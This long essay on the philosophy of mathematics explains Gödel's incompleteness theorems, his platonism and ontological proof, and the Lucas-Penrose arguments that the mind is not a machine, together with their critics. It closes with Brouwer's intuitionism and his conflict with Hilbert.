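The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. In 1931 Gödel showed that any such system, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical sentences.

He first gave every formula and every proof a number, much as a computer stores text as digits. "This is a proof of that formula" then becomes a relation between two numbers, which anyone can check by calculation and which the system can express. He also needed a sentence about itself that did not use a word like "this". Quotation gives an idea of how to build one:

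"is unprovable when written after its own quotation" is unprovable when written after its own quotation.

Writing the quoted phrase after its own quotation reproduces the whole sentence, so the sentence is about itself. Gödel did the same with numbers. For a system *F*, he constructed an arithmetical sentence, G(*F*), that is true exactly when no number encodes a proof of G(*F*) in *F*.

Suppose *F* proved G(*F*). That proof would have a number, and *F* could prove by calculation that the number encodes a proof of G(*F*). *F* would then prove that such a number exists, which contradicts G(*F*). So if *F* is consistent, it does not prove G(*F*), and G(*F*) is true because it asserts only that *F* does not prove it. To show that *F* does not refute G(*F*) either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency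 is enough.

The second theorem follows because the first part of this reasoning can be formalized in *F*, so *F* proves "if *F* is consistent, then G(*F*)". If *F* also proved its own consistency, it would prove G(*F*), which we have just ruled out. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

A stronger system can often prove the consistency of a weaker one. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but a system that also covers sets of numbers can. That larger system's consistency can in turn be proved in one that also covers sets of sets of numbers, though not in the larger system itself, and so on.

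The common claim that we can "see" that G(*F*) is true, although *F* cannot prove it, holds only if we know that *F* is consistent. If *F* is inconsistent, it proves everything, including G(*F*), and then G(*F*) is false. Without knowing anything special about *F*, we can see only that G(*F*) is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that too.

### The Gibbs lecture

On 26 December 1951 Gödel gave the American Mathematical Society's Gibbs Lecture at Brown University. He distinguished what a particular formal system can prove, what the human mind could prove in principle (ignoring death, fatigue and shortage of paper), and what is true. Koellner (2018) follows Gödel's argument step by step in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*.

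The theorems directly concern only formal systems and truth. No system whose axioms are correct proves every mathematical truth, because it cannot prove its own consistency. To say anything about the mind, Gödel had to suppose that someone presents a set of axioms and rules, claims to perceive with certainty that they are all correct, and adds that they contain all the mathematics he could ever prove. This person contradicts himself, because if he perceives that the axioms and rules are correct, he also perceives that they are consistent, and they cannot prove that.

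This leaves open the possibility, as Gödel explicitly said, that some system produces exactly what humans can prove, provided that we can never be certain it is correct. The mind would then be equivalent, in pure mathematics, to a machine that cannot fully understand its own functioning, and we might mistakenly take that inability as a sign that the mind has no limits.

However, the consistency of this hidden system would be a truth of arithmetic that no human could ever prove. Gödel therefore concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable, or both. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

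Gödel was convinced that the first half was true and the second false. According to Sieg, he had already claimed in 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. But he did not think he could prove it, and he told Hao Wang that a proof would have to wait until someone resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

Some logicians think that even the disjunction goes too far. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, quotes George Boolos, who saw a gap between a theorem about what a machine can print and a claim about every proof a human mind can conceive. Boolos found it unclear what it means for a mind to be a Turing machine. Koellner answers part of this worry by giving axioms for the idealized mind. It knows every logical truth and whatever follows from what it knows, everything it knows is true, and whenever it knows something, it knows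 that it knows it. The disjunction follows from these axioms together with axioms for arithmetic and truth.

The assumptions are strong. Some logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles, and Koellner himself doubts that the idealization makes sense. Avron (2020) disputes a claim of consensus on the disjunction and lists six critics, including Boolos, Feferman and Koellner. Gödel's result is therefore best stated as a conditional: if there is a definite collection of humanly provable statements, and all of them are true, then the disjunction holds.

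### Gödel's platonism

Gödel thought that either half of the disjunction would count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it seems to be more than the brain, which looks like a finite machine made of neurons. If there are absolutely unsolvable problems, mathematics does not seem to be our creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates.

The second inference is doubtful. People invented chess, yet nobody knows whether White can force a win. Gödel anticipated this kind of objection. He granted that engineers can't always predict what their machines will do, but said this is only because they build them from material they did not create. Any such material in mathematics, he argued, would itself be objective. But a critic can accept that the rules of chess have objective consequences without believing that chess objects existed before the game. The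 argument therefore supports objective mathematical truth better than it supports platonism.

Another of Gödel's arguments compares mathematics with perception. In a 1944 essay on Russell, he wrote that assuming sets exist is as legitimate as assuming physical bodies do, because we need sets for a satisfactory account of mathematics just as we need bodies for one of our sense perceptions. Twenty years later he added that we have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms of set theory force themselves on us as true. He thought that mathematical intuition, like perception, can be incomplete or mistaken and still be about something real.

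The obvious difficulty with comparing mathematical intuition to sight is that we see a table because light travels from it to our eyes, and nothing similar reaches us from a set. In 1973 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf developed this into what is still the standard objection to platonism, that it makes mathematical knowledge mysterious. Gödel's own experience also suggests that the analogy is weaker than he hoped. The standard axioms of set theory do not settle Cantor's continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about how many points there are on a line. Gödel expected people to recognize new axioms that would settle it. Around 1970 he drafted an argument from such axioms that the hypothesis was probably false, but the set theorist D. A. Martin found a mistake in it. Gödel then drafted another argument, from an axiom he considered highly plausible, that the hypothesis was true.

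This doesn't refute him, since eyes are also fallible. But when two people disagree about what they see, they can usually walk closer or use a ruler. Gödel proposed one substitute for such checks, which was to accept an axiom if it has many consequences that mathematicians can verify in other ways, as physicists accept a hypothesis. Set theorists still argue for new axioms this way, and they can do so whether or not they believe that people perceive sets.

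Gödel had not always been so confident about platonism. Feferman quotes a 1933 lecture in which Gödel said that the axioms of set theory, taken as meaningful statements, presuppose a platonism that "cannot satisfy any critical mind". Yet in the 1970s he said he had been a realist about mathematics since about 1925. Either he remembered his development as simpler than it was, or the 1933 remark did not reflect his settled view. Feferman estimated that few philosophers of mathematics shared Gödel's platonism about set theory, although milder forms of platonism remain common.

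From 1959 Gödel studied the work of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which aims to describe exactly how things appear to consciousness. He hoped that this method would clarify basic mathematical concepts and so lead to new axioms. He set out the plan in a lecture he wrote around 1961 but never delivered. The plan led to no axiom that mathematicians now use.

### What he kept in the drawer

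As a student, Gödel attended meetings of the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists around Moritz Schlick. According to American Scientist (2024), he mostly kept quiet during its debates, and some members found the platonic view of mathematics primitive. He was still reluctant to publish philosophy after he became famous. In the 1950s he wrote six versions of an essay against Rudolf Carnap's view that mathematics is a matter of linguistic convention, then withdrew it. The Gibbs lecture appeared only in 1995, seventeen years after his death.

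Gödel was even more secretive about his proof that God exists, a modern version of Anselm's ontological argument. It defines a godlike being as one that has every "positive" property. Axioms about positive properties imply that such a being is possible. The proof also assumes that necessary existence is a positive property, so a godlike being must exist if it is possible at all. Gödel showed the proof to the logician Dana Scott in 1970 but did not publish it, reportedly because he feared that people would think he believed in God, when he was only doing logic.

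Gödel's ontological proof has been widely read but has convinced few people that God exists. In 1987 Jordan Howard Sobel showed that its axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true, so that nothing could have happened otherwise. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo later checked the proof by computer and found that Scott's version is consistent but that the version in Gödel's notes, which has a slightly different definition, is not. Logicians have repaired the proof in several ways. Someone who doubts that God exists can still doubt the axioms about positive properties, and formal rigour is no reason to accept them.

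### Lucas's argument and Penrose's first version

Gödel had declined to argue that the theorem alone shows the mind to be more than a machine. Others did argue this. Nagel and Newman, in *Concluding Reflections*, the last chapter of their popular book on Gödel's proof, wrote that the brain seems to embody rules far more powerful than those of any machine then conceived. Gödel was unhappy with their reasoning. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas went further. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, argued roughly as follows:

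1. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic corresponds to some formal system *F*.
2. If *F* is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(*F*).
3. We can see that G(*F*) is true.
4. So we can do something that this machine can't, and we are not this machine.
5. The same goes for any other machine that someone proposes as a model of the mind.

Adding G(*F*) to the machine as a new axiom does not help, because this makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

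The weak point is step 3. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Hilary Putnam had already told Lucas in conversation that if we are formal systems, we may be unable to establish our own consistency, or may be inconsistent. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes we correct when we notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also argued that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. But an assumption we have to make could still be false, and an unnoticed inconsistency would do no visible harm.

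Benacerraf added in 1967 that a system matching the whole of human mathematical ability might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help him write the sentence down, but he would still have to know that it was true.

Koellner shows how much this would take by adding the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The resulting system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Anyone who could always see whether a system was consistent could therefore settle the Riemann hypothesis and every other problem of the same logical form. No machine can do that, so crediting the mind with this power at the outset assumes the conclusion.

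Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He was then a professor of mathematics at Oxford and had proved, in 1965, that a collapsing star must under general conditions form a singularity, for which he later shared a Nobel Prize. He tried to supply what Lucas had lacked, which was a reason to think that we could see the soundness of our own procedure (a system is sound if everything it proves is true):

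1. Suppose that mathematicians judge what is true by following an algorithm.
2. Mathematicians can convince one another, so they must all be using equivalent algorithms.
3. Mathematical proof does not rest on obscure rules that nobody understands. Each step reduces to something simple and obvious.
4. So we could come to know this algorithm and see that it is sound.
5. We would then see that its Gödel sentence is true, which the algorithm itself cannot establish.
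6. So mathematicians are not following an algorithm.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Every step of a written proof can be obvious even if the brain process that finds and checks those steps is too complicated for anyone to survey. People recognize faces easily and can say why two photographs look alike, but they learn almost nothing from this about how their visual system works.

### Shadows of the Mind

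*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) is a long reply to such objections. In its second chapter, Penrose concludes only that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound. This is in effect Gödel's own conditional, and few critics dispute it. In the third chapter, he tries to show that they also can't be using a sound algorithm whose soundness they could not know.

He first imagines that someone shows us the algorithm as a list of axioms and rules. He argues that we would recognize each axiom as true and could hardly be relying on a rule that looked dubious, so we would see that the whole system was sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objects that a program that simulates a brain need not take this form. It might process a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". One can always translate such a program into axioms and rules, but a single rule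 may be as complicated as the original program. Putnam criticized the book on similar grounds.

Penrose also argued that natural selection could not have produced such an algorithm, because it would have to deal correctly with questions about infinite sets that made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thought evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding. A computationalist can say almost the same, that evolution favoured a general capacity for reasoning and mathematics was a by-product. They would still disagree about whether that capacity is computable.

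His third approach was to imagine engineers who build robots that can do mathematics. Perhaps nobody would understand the finished robots, since they would have learned and evolved, but the engineers would know the procedures they had used to make them. Penrose argued that one could use those procedures to construct a formal system containing everything the robots would ever assert with complete certainty. The robots could then apply Gödel's theorem to that system, which would lead to a contradiction, but only if they are entitled to be certain that their most confident assertions are all true. Penrose spent several sections arguing that allowing for the robots' occasional errors would not avoid the contradiction.

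Feferman found many technical errors in the book's treatment of logic. For example, Penrose wrote that adding either G(*F*) or its negation to a consistent system *F* keeps it consistent. This is true of the negation but not always of G(*F*). Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is a consistent system, but adding its G(*F*), which is equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent, contradicts that axiom. Feferman did not think that such errors by themselves undermined Penrose's argument, and Penrose (1996) accepted the corrections.

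### Do we know that we are sound?

Penrose was more troubled that almost none of his nine reviewers in the journal *Psyche* had discussed what he considered his central new argument. Only Chalmers had. In Penrose's version, "I am *F*" is short for "*F* contains every method of mathematical proof that humans could in principle use", and the argument runs:

1. Suppose I am *F*.
2. Then *F* is sound, because human methods of proof are sound.
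3. Let *F*′ be *F* with the added axiom "I am *F*". On our supposition the axiom is true, so *F*′ is sound too.
4. So G(*F*′) is true.
5. I have just derived G(*F*′) from "I am *F*" by my own methods. *F* contains those methods and *F*′ contains that axiom, so *F*′ can derive it as well.
6. By Gödel's theorem, a sound *F*′ cannot derive G(*F*′).
7. So I am not *F*, and the same reasoning works for any other system.

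This is much better than Lucas's argument because nobody has to inspect *F* to see that it is sound. Its soundness follows from the supposition that we are *F*. Chalmers considered the argument free of the obvious flaws in the earlier versions and at first saw no decisive refutation. He eventually traced the problem to step 2, which requires us to know that our own methods are sound.

He argued that this supposed knowledge leads to a contradiction even if we are not machines. His proof, which adapts a theorem of Martin Löb and which Daryl McCullough suggested to him, concerns anyone who can do arithmetic and reason about his own beliefs. Suppose that whenever such a person can assert something with certainty, he can also assert that he believes it, and that he knows these facts about himself. Suppose he is also certain that his beliefs are consistent. By Gödel's method we can construct a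 sentence *S* that is true exactly when he does not believe *S*. He can now reason as follows:

1. If I believed *S*, I would believe that I believe it.
2. I would also believe that I do not believe it, because that is what *S* amounts to.
3. My beliefs would then be inconsistent, and I am certain that they are not.
4. So I do not believe *S*, which means that *S* is true.

But he has now proved *S*, so he believes it, and his beliefs are inconsistent after all. None of this reasoning involves a computer. If certainty about our own consistency is contradictory by itself, then a contradiction derived from this certainty cannot show that we are not machines. Chalmers concluded that we may be sound, but cannot know it with the certainty that Penrose's argument requires.

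Most people find this odd, since mathematicians plainly trust their methods. But mathematicians can trust each method they use without being certain of the whole collection, just as someone who writes a long textbook may be confident of every statement in it and still expect readers to find a mistake.

Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only if the beliefs can be about anything. He restricted his argument to statements that some particular computation never stops. A being that asserted all the true statements of this kind and nothing else could trust itself without contradiction, because the troublesome sentence *S* is not of this kind and the being would never have to assert it. He pointed out that reasoning about all sets without restriction likewise leads to Russell's paradox, but mathematicians don't conclude that they can't reason about sets.

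The example shows that restricted self-trust can be harmless, but it is less clear that it is enough for Penrose's argument. "I am *F*" is a statement about everything humans can prove, and "*F* is sound" is about truth. The reasoner has to combine provability and truth and apply them to his own reasoning, even if his final conclusions are only about computations.

Logicians have since tried to formalize the argument. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that it needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements containing those same notions, which leads to paradox unless they are carefully restricted. He built a system with suitable restrictions in which Gödel's disjunction is provable but Penrose's argument fails. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalization. One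 can repair the strategy so that the conclusion follows, but only by relying on a pathological feature of the repaired theory, which makes the result implausible. Gödel had said that a proof would need a solution to these paradoxes. There are now several good candidates, but none has yet produced the proof he expected.

### What logicians accept

Most logicians accept that if we are a particular machine, we cannot know with mathematical certainty both that we are that machine and that it is sound. They deny that it follows that we are not machines at all. Koellner's first paper uses results of William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson to show why this doesn't follow. Even with the generous axioms about the idealized mind, it is consistent to suppose that the mind is a machine and knows that it is one, though it cannot know which one.

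The distinction comes from Frege and depends on where "there is" appears in a sentence. A person can know that there is a winning ticket in a raffle without there being a ticket that he knows will win. Similarly, "I know that there is a machine that I am" differs from "there is a machine that I know I am". Gödel's theorem rules out only the second, but Lucas and Penrose needed to show that the mind is not a machine at all.

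One can reject Penrose's argument without believing that the mind is a computer. Feferman thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. Martin Davis, who helped to found the modern theory of computation, held the opposite view. According to *Martin Davis* (2025), he believed that human brains can't escape incompleteness, but still wrote that Gödel's theorem "has nothing decisive to contribute to the discussion". Because Feferman and Davis both rejected the argument despite disagreeing about its conclusion, it is less likely that critics simply assumed there had to be a flaw, as Penrose suspected.

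Lucas and Penrose both continued to defend their conclusion, and Penrose said he knew many people who found the simple form of the argument persuasive. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies the argument among the objections that, if correct, would make consciousness in digital computers strictly impossible. That conclusion requires another premise, which connects consciousness with the ability to recognize mathematical truths. Penrose proposed that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Chalmers asked why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to experience any more than computation should.

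Recent technical work has mostly moved away from comparing minds with machines. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) derives limits on AI systems in the manner of Gödel and Turing, but expressly does not aim to separate AI from human reasoning. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) makes the more surprising claim that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency. It argues that Gödel's consistency sentence is stronger than consistency requires, and that Peano arithmetic can establish consistency in Hilbert's sense, roughly that no actual derivation ends in a contradiction. On this view, Lucas and Penrose were wrong to think that a machine cannot establish its own consistency.

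That would weaken the usual presentation of the argument but would not refute it. Even on the paper's account, a consistent system still cannot prove Gödel's sentence. Lucas could reply that humans see the truth of that sentence, whatever one calls it, and his critics would again ask how humans know that the system is consistent.

### The same theorem in different hands

Penrose understood Gödel's theorem. He made mistakes about its variants, but he could correct them without changing his main argument, and the version he used was right. He was also original, since his new argument took logicians years to analyse. So neither a misunderstanding of the theorem nor a lack of originality explains why his conclusion convinced so few specialists.

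Part of the explanation is that Gödel distinguished what he believed from what he had proved. He thought it highly unlikely that a machine could match the mathematical mind, but he still described exactly how one might. Penrose recognized the same possibility in 1996, when he granted that an unknowable algorithm was logically possible but asked whether it was plausible. That is a reasonable question, and often the right one in physics, where theorists can ignore far-fetched alternatives until experimental evidence requires them. But an argument from plausibility is much weaker than the theorem it starts from, and it will persuade only those who already find computational accounts of the mind far-fetched.

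Penrose also judged the plausibility of his opponents' view from a version that few of them held, in which the mind is a tidy list of axioms. Mathematics seldom requires imagining the best form of a view one rejects, because a proof by contradiction needs only the assumption as stated. Penrose's working habits may have made it harder for him to imagine his opponents' best case. He described gathering a few key points from others, thinking mostly alone and returning to the literature late. This can work very well in mathematics, where a proof can be correct however little its author has read, but in philosophy the important objections are often ones the author hasn't heard.

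Penrose had also held his conclusion since 1952 or 1953. He was then a graduate student in algebraic geometry at Cambridge, and he first learned the details of the theorem by sitting in on a logic course. Until then he had been close to believing that the mind is a computer, but the simple form of the argument persuaded him otherwise at once. He wrote four decades later that it had always been good enough for him. The elaborate versions were for other people, so he had less reason to give up the conclusion when one of them failed.

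Gödel did not always show the same restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* records that in 1949 he published a philosophical paper on relativity alongside his discovery of solutions to Einstein's equations that describe rotating universes, in which a traveller could visit his own past. Gödel inferred that time does not really pass in those universes, and then that it does not pass in ours either, since whether time passes should not depend on how matter happens to be distributed. Physicists accept the solutions, but few philosophers have accepted his conclusion about our universe. He later claimed that Turing had made a philosophical error, again trying to show that the mind surpasses machines, but this also persuaded few people.

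Gödel and Penrose differ partly in the kinds of conclusion they drew. Gödel was most persuasive when he claimed little more than the theorem gave him, and less so when he relied on premises about minds, time or God that nobody could prove. His reluctance to publish also makes him look better by comparison. Penrose put his arguments in bestselling books and answered his critics point by point, while Gödel left many of his weaker arguments in unpublished papers, which scholars read as evidence of what he thought and seldom as claims he had to defend.

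## Brouwer: a philosophy used to reform mathematics

Gödel and Penrose argued from a theorem to a view of the mind. Brouwer argued in the opposite direction, and he gave up the mathematics that conflicted with his view. That view, intuitionism, is that mathematical objects are mental constructions and that a statement is true only when a construction proves it. Few mathematicians ever accepted intuitionism, but many people now use the logic that came out of it without any interest in Brouwer's theory of the mind.

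### The topologist

Brouwer (1881–1966) learned quickly outside mathematics too. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Luitzen Egbertus Jan Brouwer* (2008), he finished high school at fourteen and learned the Greek and Latin he needed for university in the next two years. He studied and then taught in Amsterdam, and between 1909 and 1913 he founded modern topology, the study of the properties a shape keeps when stretched or bent but not torn.

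His fixed-point theorem implies that if someone stretches, folds or turns a rubber disc and lays it back inside its original outline, at least one point ends up where it started. Brouwer also proved the invariance of dimension, which implies that no matching between the points of a line and those of a square can be both one-to-one and continuous. This needed a proof because Cantor had found a one-to-one matching, and Giuseppe Peano had found a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square.

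Moschovakis and Vafeiadou (2020), in *Intuitionistic Mathematics and Logic*, write that these theorems quickly gave Brouwer a reputation strong enough to support his revolutionary ideas. But he had published those ideas before he was famous, and almost nobody had noticed them. His fame therefore explains why people later listened to his ideas, but not how he came to them.

### Mysticism and the dissertation

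In 1905, while working on his doctorate, Brouwer gave lectures in Delft that became a short book, *Life, Art, and Mysticism* (English translation 1996). He described the intellect as the cause of man's downfall and science as the "last flower and ossification of culture". He thought people had lost their balance with nature because the intellect taught them to pursue one thing as a means to another, and the means then became ends. His remedy was to turn inward, away from time, space and desire. He considered language useless for this, and he mocked philosophers who discuss God or free will without sharing any feeling that would give their words meaning. He wrote that logic may accompany life outside the brain but can never guide it. In several pages he described women as a temptation that lures men from their path, and said that a woman should humbly take over a man's ignoble work.

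The translator, Van Stigt (1996), in *Introduction to Life, Art, and Mysticism*, calls the book a "seemingly contradictory" rebellion against rationalism by a man who brought rigour to mathematics and logic. Brouwer hardly argued for his claims but asserted them, quoted mystics and insulted people who disagreed. Nothing in the book suggests that its author would become a master of proof. Even so, it contains two ideas that he soon applied to mathematics, that thought comes before language and that logic only describes what thought has already done.

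Brouwer's supervisor, the applied mathematician Diederik Korteweg, found too much of this in the draft dissertation and made him take it out. Korteweg told him that the draft's pessimism and mystical attitude to life had nothing to do with the foundations of mathematics, and that someone could reject them entirely and still share Brouwer's views on foundations. The Korteweg-de Vries Institute's *Students and teaching of D.J. Korteweg* praises Korteweg's conscientiousness and courage in supervising the thesis at all.

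In the version that Brouwer defended in 1907, mathematics begins with the experience of time. One moment gives way to another, and we hold the remembered moment and the present one together in our minds. This gives us the number two, and repeating the step gives the other whole numbers. Kant had also based mathematics on intuitions of time and space, but Brouwer dropped space because mathematicians had since discovered geometries that contradict Euclid's. On this account, mathematics is something people do in their heads. Language helps them remember it and tell others about it, and logic is the study of patterns in that language. Logic therefore depends on mathematics, contrary to Frege's logicism, which based arithmetic on logic.

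Brouwer also concluded that the consistency of a set of axioms does not show that anything satisfies them, because only a construction can. He tried to rebuild Cantor's theory of infinite sets on this basis, and rejected most of Cantor's larger infinities because he could not construct them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luitzen Egbertus Jan Brouwer* stresses that this general philosophy, rather than the discovery of paradoxes such as Russell's, led him to intuitionism.

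### The attack on excluded middle

Under the law of excluded middle, every statement is either true or false, so "*A* or not *A*" always holds. Brouwer still accepted this law in his dissertation, but only because he thought it was empty. He read "a function is differentiable or it is not" as "if it is not differentiable, then it is not differentiable". A year later he saw that this reading was wrong.

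If truth requires a construction, then so does the truth of statements containing "or" and "not". To prove "*A* or *B*", one must prove *A* or prove *B*, and know which. To prove "not *A*", one must show that any proof of *A* would lead to a contradiction. Claiming that "*A* or not *A*" always holds then means claiming that we can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Hilbert had said in 1900 that every definite mathematical problem can be settled, but he had not proved it, and Brouwer saw no sign of a proof.

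He published this in 1908 as "The unreliability of the logical principles". Van Atten and Sundholm (2015), in *L.E.J. Brouwer's 'Unreliability of the logical principles'*, recount that he sent it to a new Dutch philosophy journal, where most of the editors admitted they had understood very little of it. They accepted it mainly because he had promised clearer sequels, which he may never have started.

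In the paper, Brouwer accepts excluded middle for finite collections. To find out whether some even number below a million has a certain property, one can check them all, and Brouwer remarked that a machine or a trained animal could do this. An infinite collection has no last case, so one may check forever without finding out. He later argued that people trusted the law because they had taken their logic from finite collections, forgotten where it came from, and applied it to infinite ones. This is a good argument, since people had made similar mistakes before. For example, they had assumed that a collection always has more members than any part of it that leaves something out. This is true of finite collections, but there are as many even numbers as whole numbers.

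Brouwer's objection to the law of excluded middle was not entirely new. Leopold Kronecker, a Berlin mathematician, had objected in 1882 to definitions that come with no method for deciding whether something satisfies them. In 1904 his student Jules Molk wrote that deriving a contradiction from the opposite of a statement is not enough to prove the statement. Van Atten and Sundholm found no evidence that Brouwer had read Molk, and they credit Brouwer alone with developing mathematics as a whole without the unreliable uses of the law.

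### A number that nobody can call zero or not zero

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. Nobody has proved it or found an exception.

We can define a number *r* between 0 and 1 by its decimal digits. The *n*th digit is 1 if 2*n* + 2 is the smallest exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and otherwise it is 0. The first three digits are 0, because 4, 6 and 8 are not exceptions. Computers have found no exceptions among the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so roughly the first 2 × 10¹⁸ digits are 0. Anyone with enough time can work out any particular digit, so *r* is well-defined even by Brouwer's standards.

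The number *r* is zero if Goldbach's conjecture is true and nonzero if there is an exception. Most mathematicians would say that one or the other must hold, whether or not anyone ever finds out which. An intuitionist will not say this, because asserting "*r* = 0 or *r* ≠ 0" means having a proof of one side. Nobody has yet proved the conjecture, which would give *r* = 0, or shown that it leads to a contradiction, which would give *r* ≠ 0.

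The intuitionist doesn't claim that *r* is some third thing, neither zero nor different from zero. That would be a contradiction, as Brouwer showed in 1908:

1. Suppose someone had refuted "*r* = 0 or *r* ≠ 0".
2. A proof that *r* = 0 would prove that statement, so it would now lead to a contradiction.
3. But this is exactly what "*r* ≠ 0" means, so we have proved that *r* ≠ 0.
4. That proves "*r* = 0 or *r* ≠ 0", which we supposed someone had refuted.

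So no one can ever refute an instance of excluded middle of this kind, although in many cases no one can assert it either. Brouwer concluded that using the law will not by itself lead to a contradiction, but that this doesn't make the results true.

If someone settles Goldbach's conjecture, the example will stop working, and an intuitionist will replace it with another open problem. This happened to a question that Brouwer and his student Arend Heyting liked to ask, whether the digits 0123456789 ever occur in a row in the decimal expansion of π. Yasumasa Kanada found them by computer in 1997, more than seventeen billion places along. A platonist would say they had been there all along. Brouwer held that there are no truths that nobody has experienced, so for him the statement became true when someone carried out the construction.

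### What the reform cost

A second number shows how much ordinary mathematics Brouwer had to give up. Let *s* equal *r* if the smallest exception to Goldbach's conjecture is divisible by 4, and −*r* if it is not. If there is no exception, *s* is zero. We can compute *s* as accurately as we like, but nobody can say whether it is at least zero or at most zero.

Until someone learns more about Goldbach's conjecture, the number 1 + *s* does not even have a decimal expansion. If the expansion began "1.", *s* would not be negative, and if it began "0.", *s* would not be positive, but neither is known yet. In a 1921 paper, Brouwer used an argument of this kind to conclude that not every real number has a decimal expansion.

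His own fixed-point theorem fails in a similar way. Its simplest version is that every continuous function *f* from the line between 0 and 1 to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Let *f* send 0 to 1/3, 1/3 to 1/3 + *s*, 2/3 to 2/3 + *s*, and 1 to 2/3, with straight lines in between.

| If *s* is | the points that *f* does not move are |
|---|---|
| positive | a single point to the right of 2/3 |
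| zero | all points from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| negative | a single point to the left of 1/3 |

For Brouwer, "there is a fixed point" means that we can construct one, which includes computing its position to within any margin. If we could compute it to within one tenth, we could establish either that the point lies to the right of 1/3 or that it lies to the left of 2/3. In the first case *s* is not negative, so the smallest exception to Goldbach's conjecture, if there is one, is divisible by 4. In the second case *s* is not positive, so that exception is not divisible by 4. Nobody knows either of these, so nobody can construct the point. Bolzano's theorem about continuous functions that change sign fails too, as we can see by applying it to the distance *f* moves each point.

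A weaker theorem still holds. For any margin, however small, one can find a point that *f* moves by less than that margin. In this example the midpoint moves by *s*, and computer checks already show that *s* is smaller than one divided by a 1 with about 2 × 10¹⁸ zeros, which is too small to matter in engineering. In 1952 Brouwer published a correction of this kind to his theorem for the sphere.

*Mass problems and intuitionistic higher-order logic* (2014) warns that such counterexamples have given people the false impression that intuitionism mainly consists of refusing to accept things. Brouwer also added to mathematics. He allowed a real number to be a choice sequence, a sequence of approximations that someone picks one after another and never finishes. A function applied to such a number has to give its answer to any required accuracy after finitely many choices, so it must give nearly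 the same answer for two numbers that begin with the same long run of choices. Brouwer used this reasoning to prove that every function defined on all the numbers from 0 to 1 is continuous, which contradicts ordinary mathematics.

A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some point is no exception, because an intuitionist would say it is not defined everywhere. If it jumps at zero, for example, nobody can work out its value for *s*. In 1928 Brouwer went further and refuted a general form of excluded middle, that every real number is either rational or irrational. If this were true, we could define a function that is 1 for rational numbers and 0 for irrational ones, and it would not be continuous.

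### Weyl, Hilbert and the *Mathematische Annalen*

When Brouwer reprinted the 1908 paper in 1919, he noted that its opinions had found few supporters. Soon afterwards, Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's and one of the best mathematicians of his generation, abandoned his own attempt to rebuild analysis and joined him. In 1921 Weyl wrote, "Brouwer – that is the revolution!"

Weyl soon returned to classical methods, and in the mid-1920s he used them for some of his finest work, on the mathematics of symmetry. He still thought that Brouwer had described better than anyone what we can know by intuition, but he wrote that mathematicians watched with pain as most of their building dissolved into mist. By 1928 he thought that Hilbert was winning. He suggested that we might judge mathematics as we judge theoretical physics, by the success of the whole rather than by whether each statement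 has its own intuitive meaning.

Hilbert compared giving up excluded middle to taking the telescope from an astronomer or forbidding a boxer to use his fists. To keep it, he proposed that mathematicians write classical mathematics as a formal system and then prove, by elementary reasoning that even Brouwer would accept, that the system could never produce a contradiction. Statements about infinite collections would then be harmless aids, much as imaginary numbers are.

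Brouwer expected Hilbert to succeed and thought it would make no difference, because a theory can be free of contradiction and still be untrue. Gödel's second theorem then made Hilbert's plan look impossible in the form he had intended. Two years later, in a result awkward for both men, Gödel translated classical arithmetic into intuitionistic arithmetic, roughly by replacing "*A* or *B*" with "not both not *A* and not *B*". Any contradiction in the classical system would translate into one in the intuitionistic system, so intuitionistic arithmetic is no safer. Many of Brouwer's sympathizers had preferred it because they thought it was, but Brouwer himself cared about truth and meaning.

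By then the two men were no longer debating. In 1928 Brouwer called for a boycott of a congress in Bologna because it did not admit the Germans as full equals. This angered Hilbert, who led the German delegation there. Hilbert was ill and believed he was dying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to keep Brouwer from becoming too influential after his death, and unlawfully dismissed him from the board of the *Mathematische Annalen*, the leading mathematical journal. Albert Einstein, also on the board, refused to support the dismissal. The whole board eventually dissolved and re-formed without Brouwer, who was left mentally broken and isolated. He did little creative work on intuitionism for most of the next twenty years.

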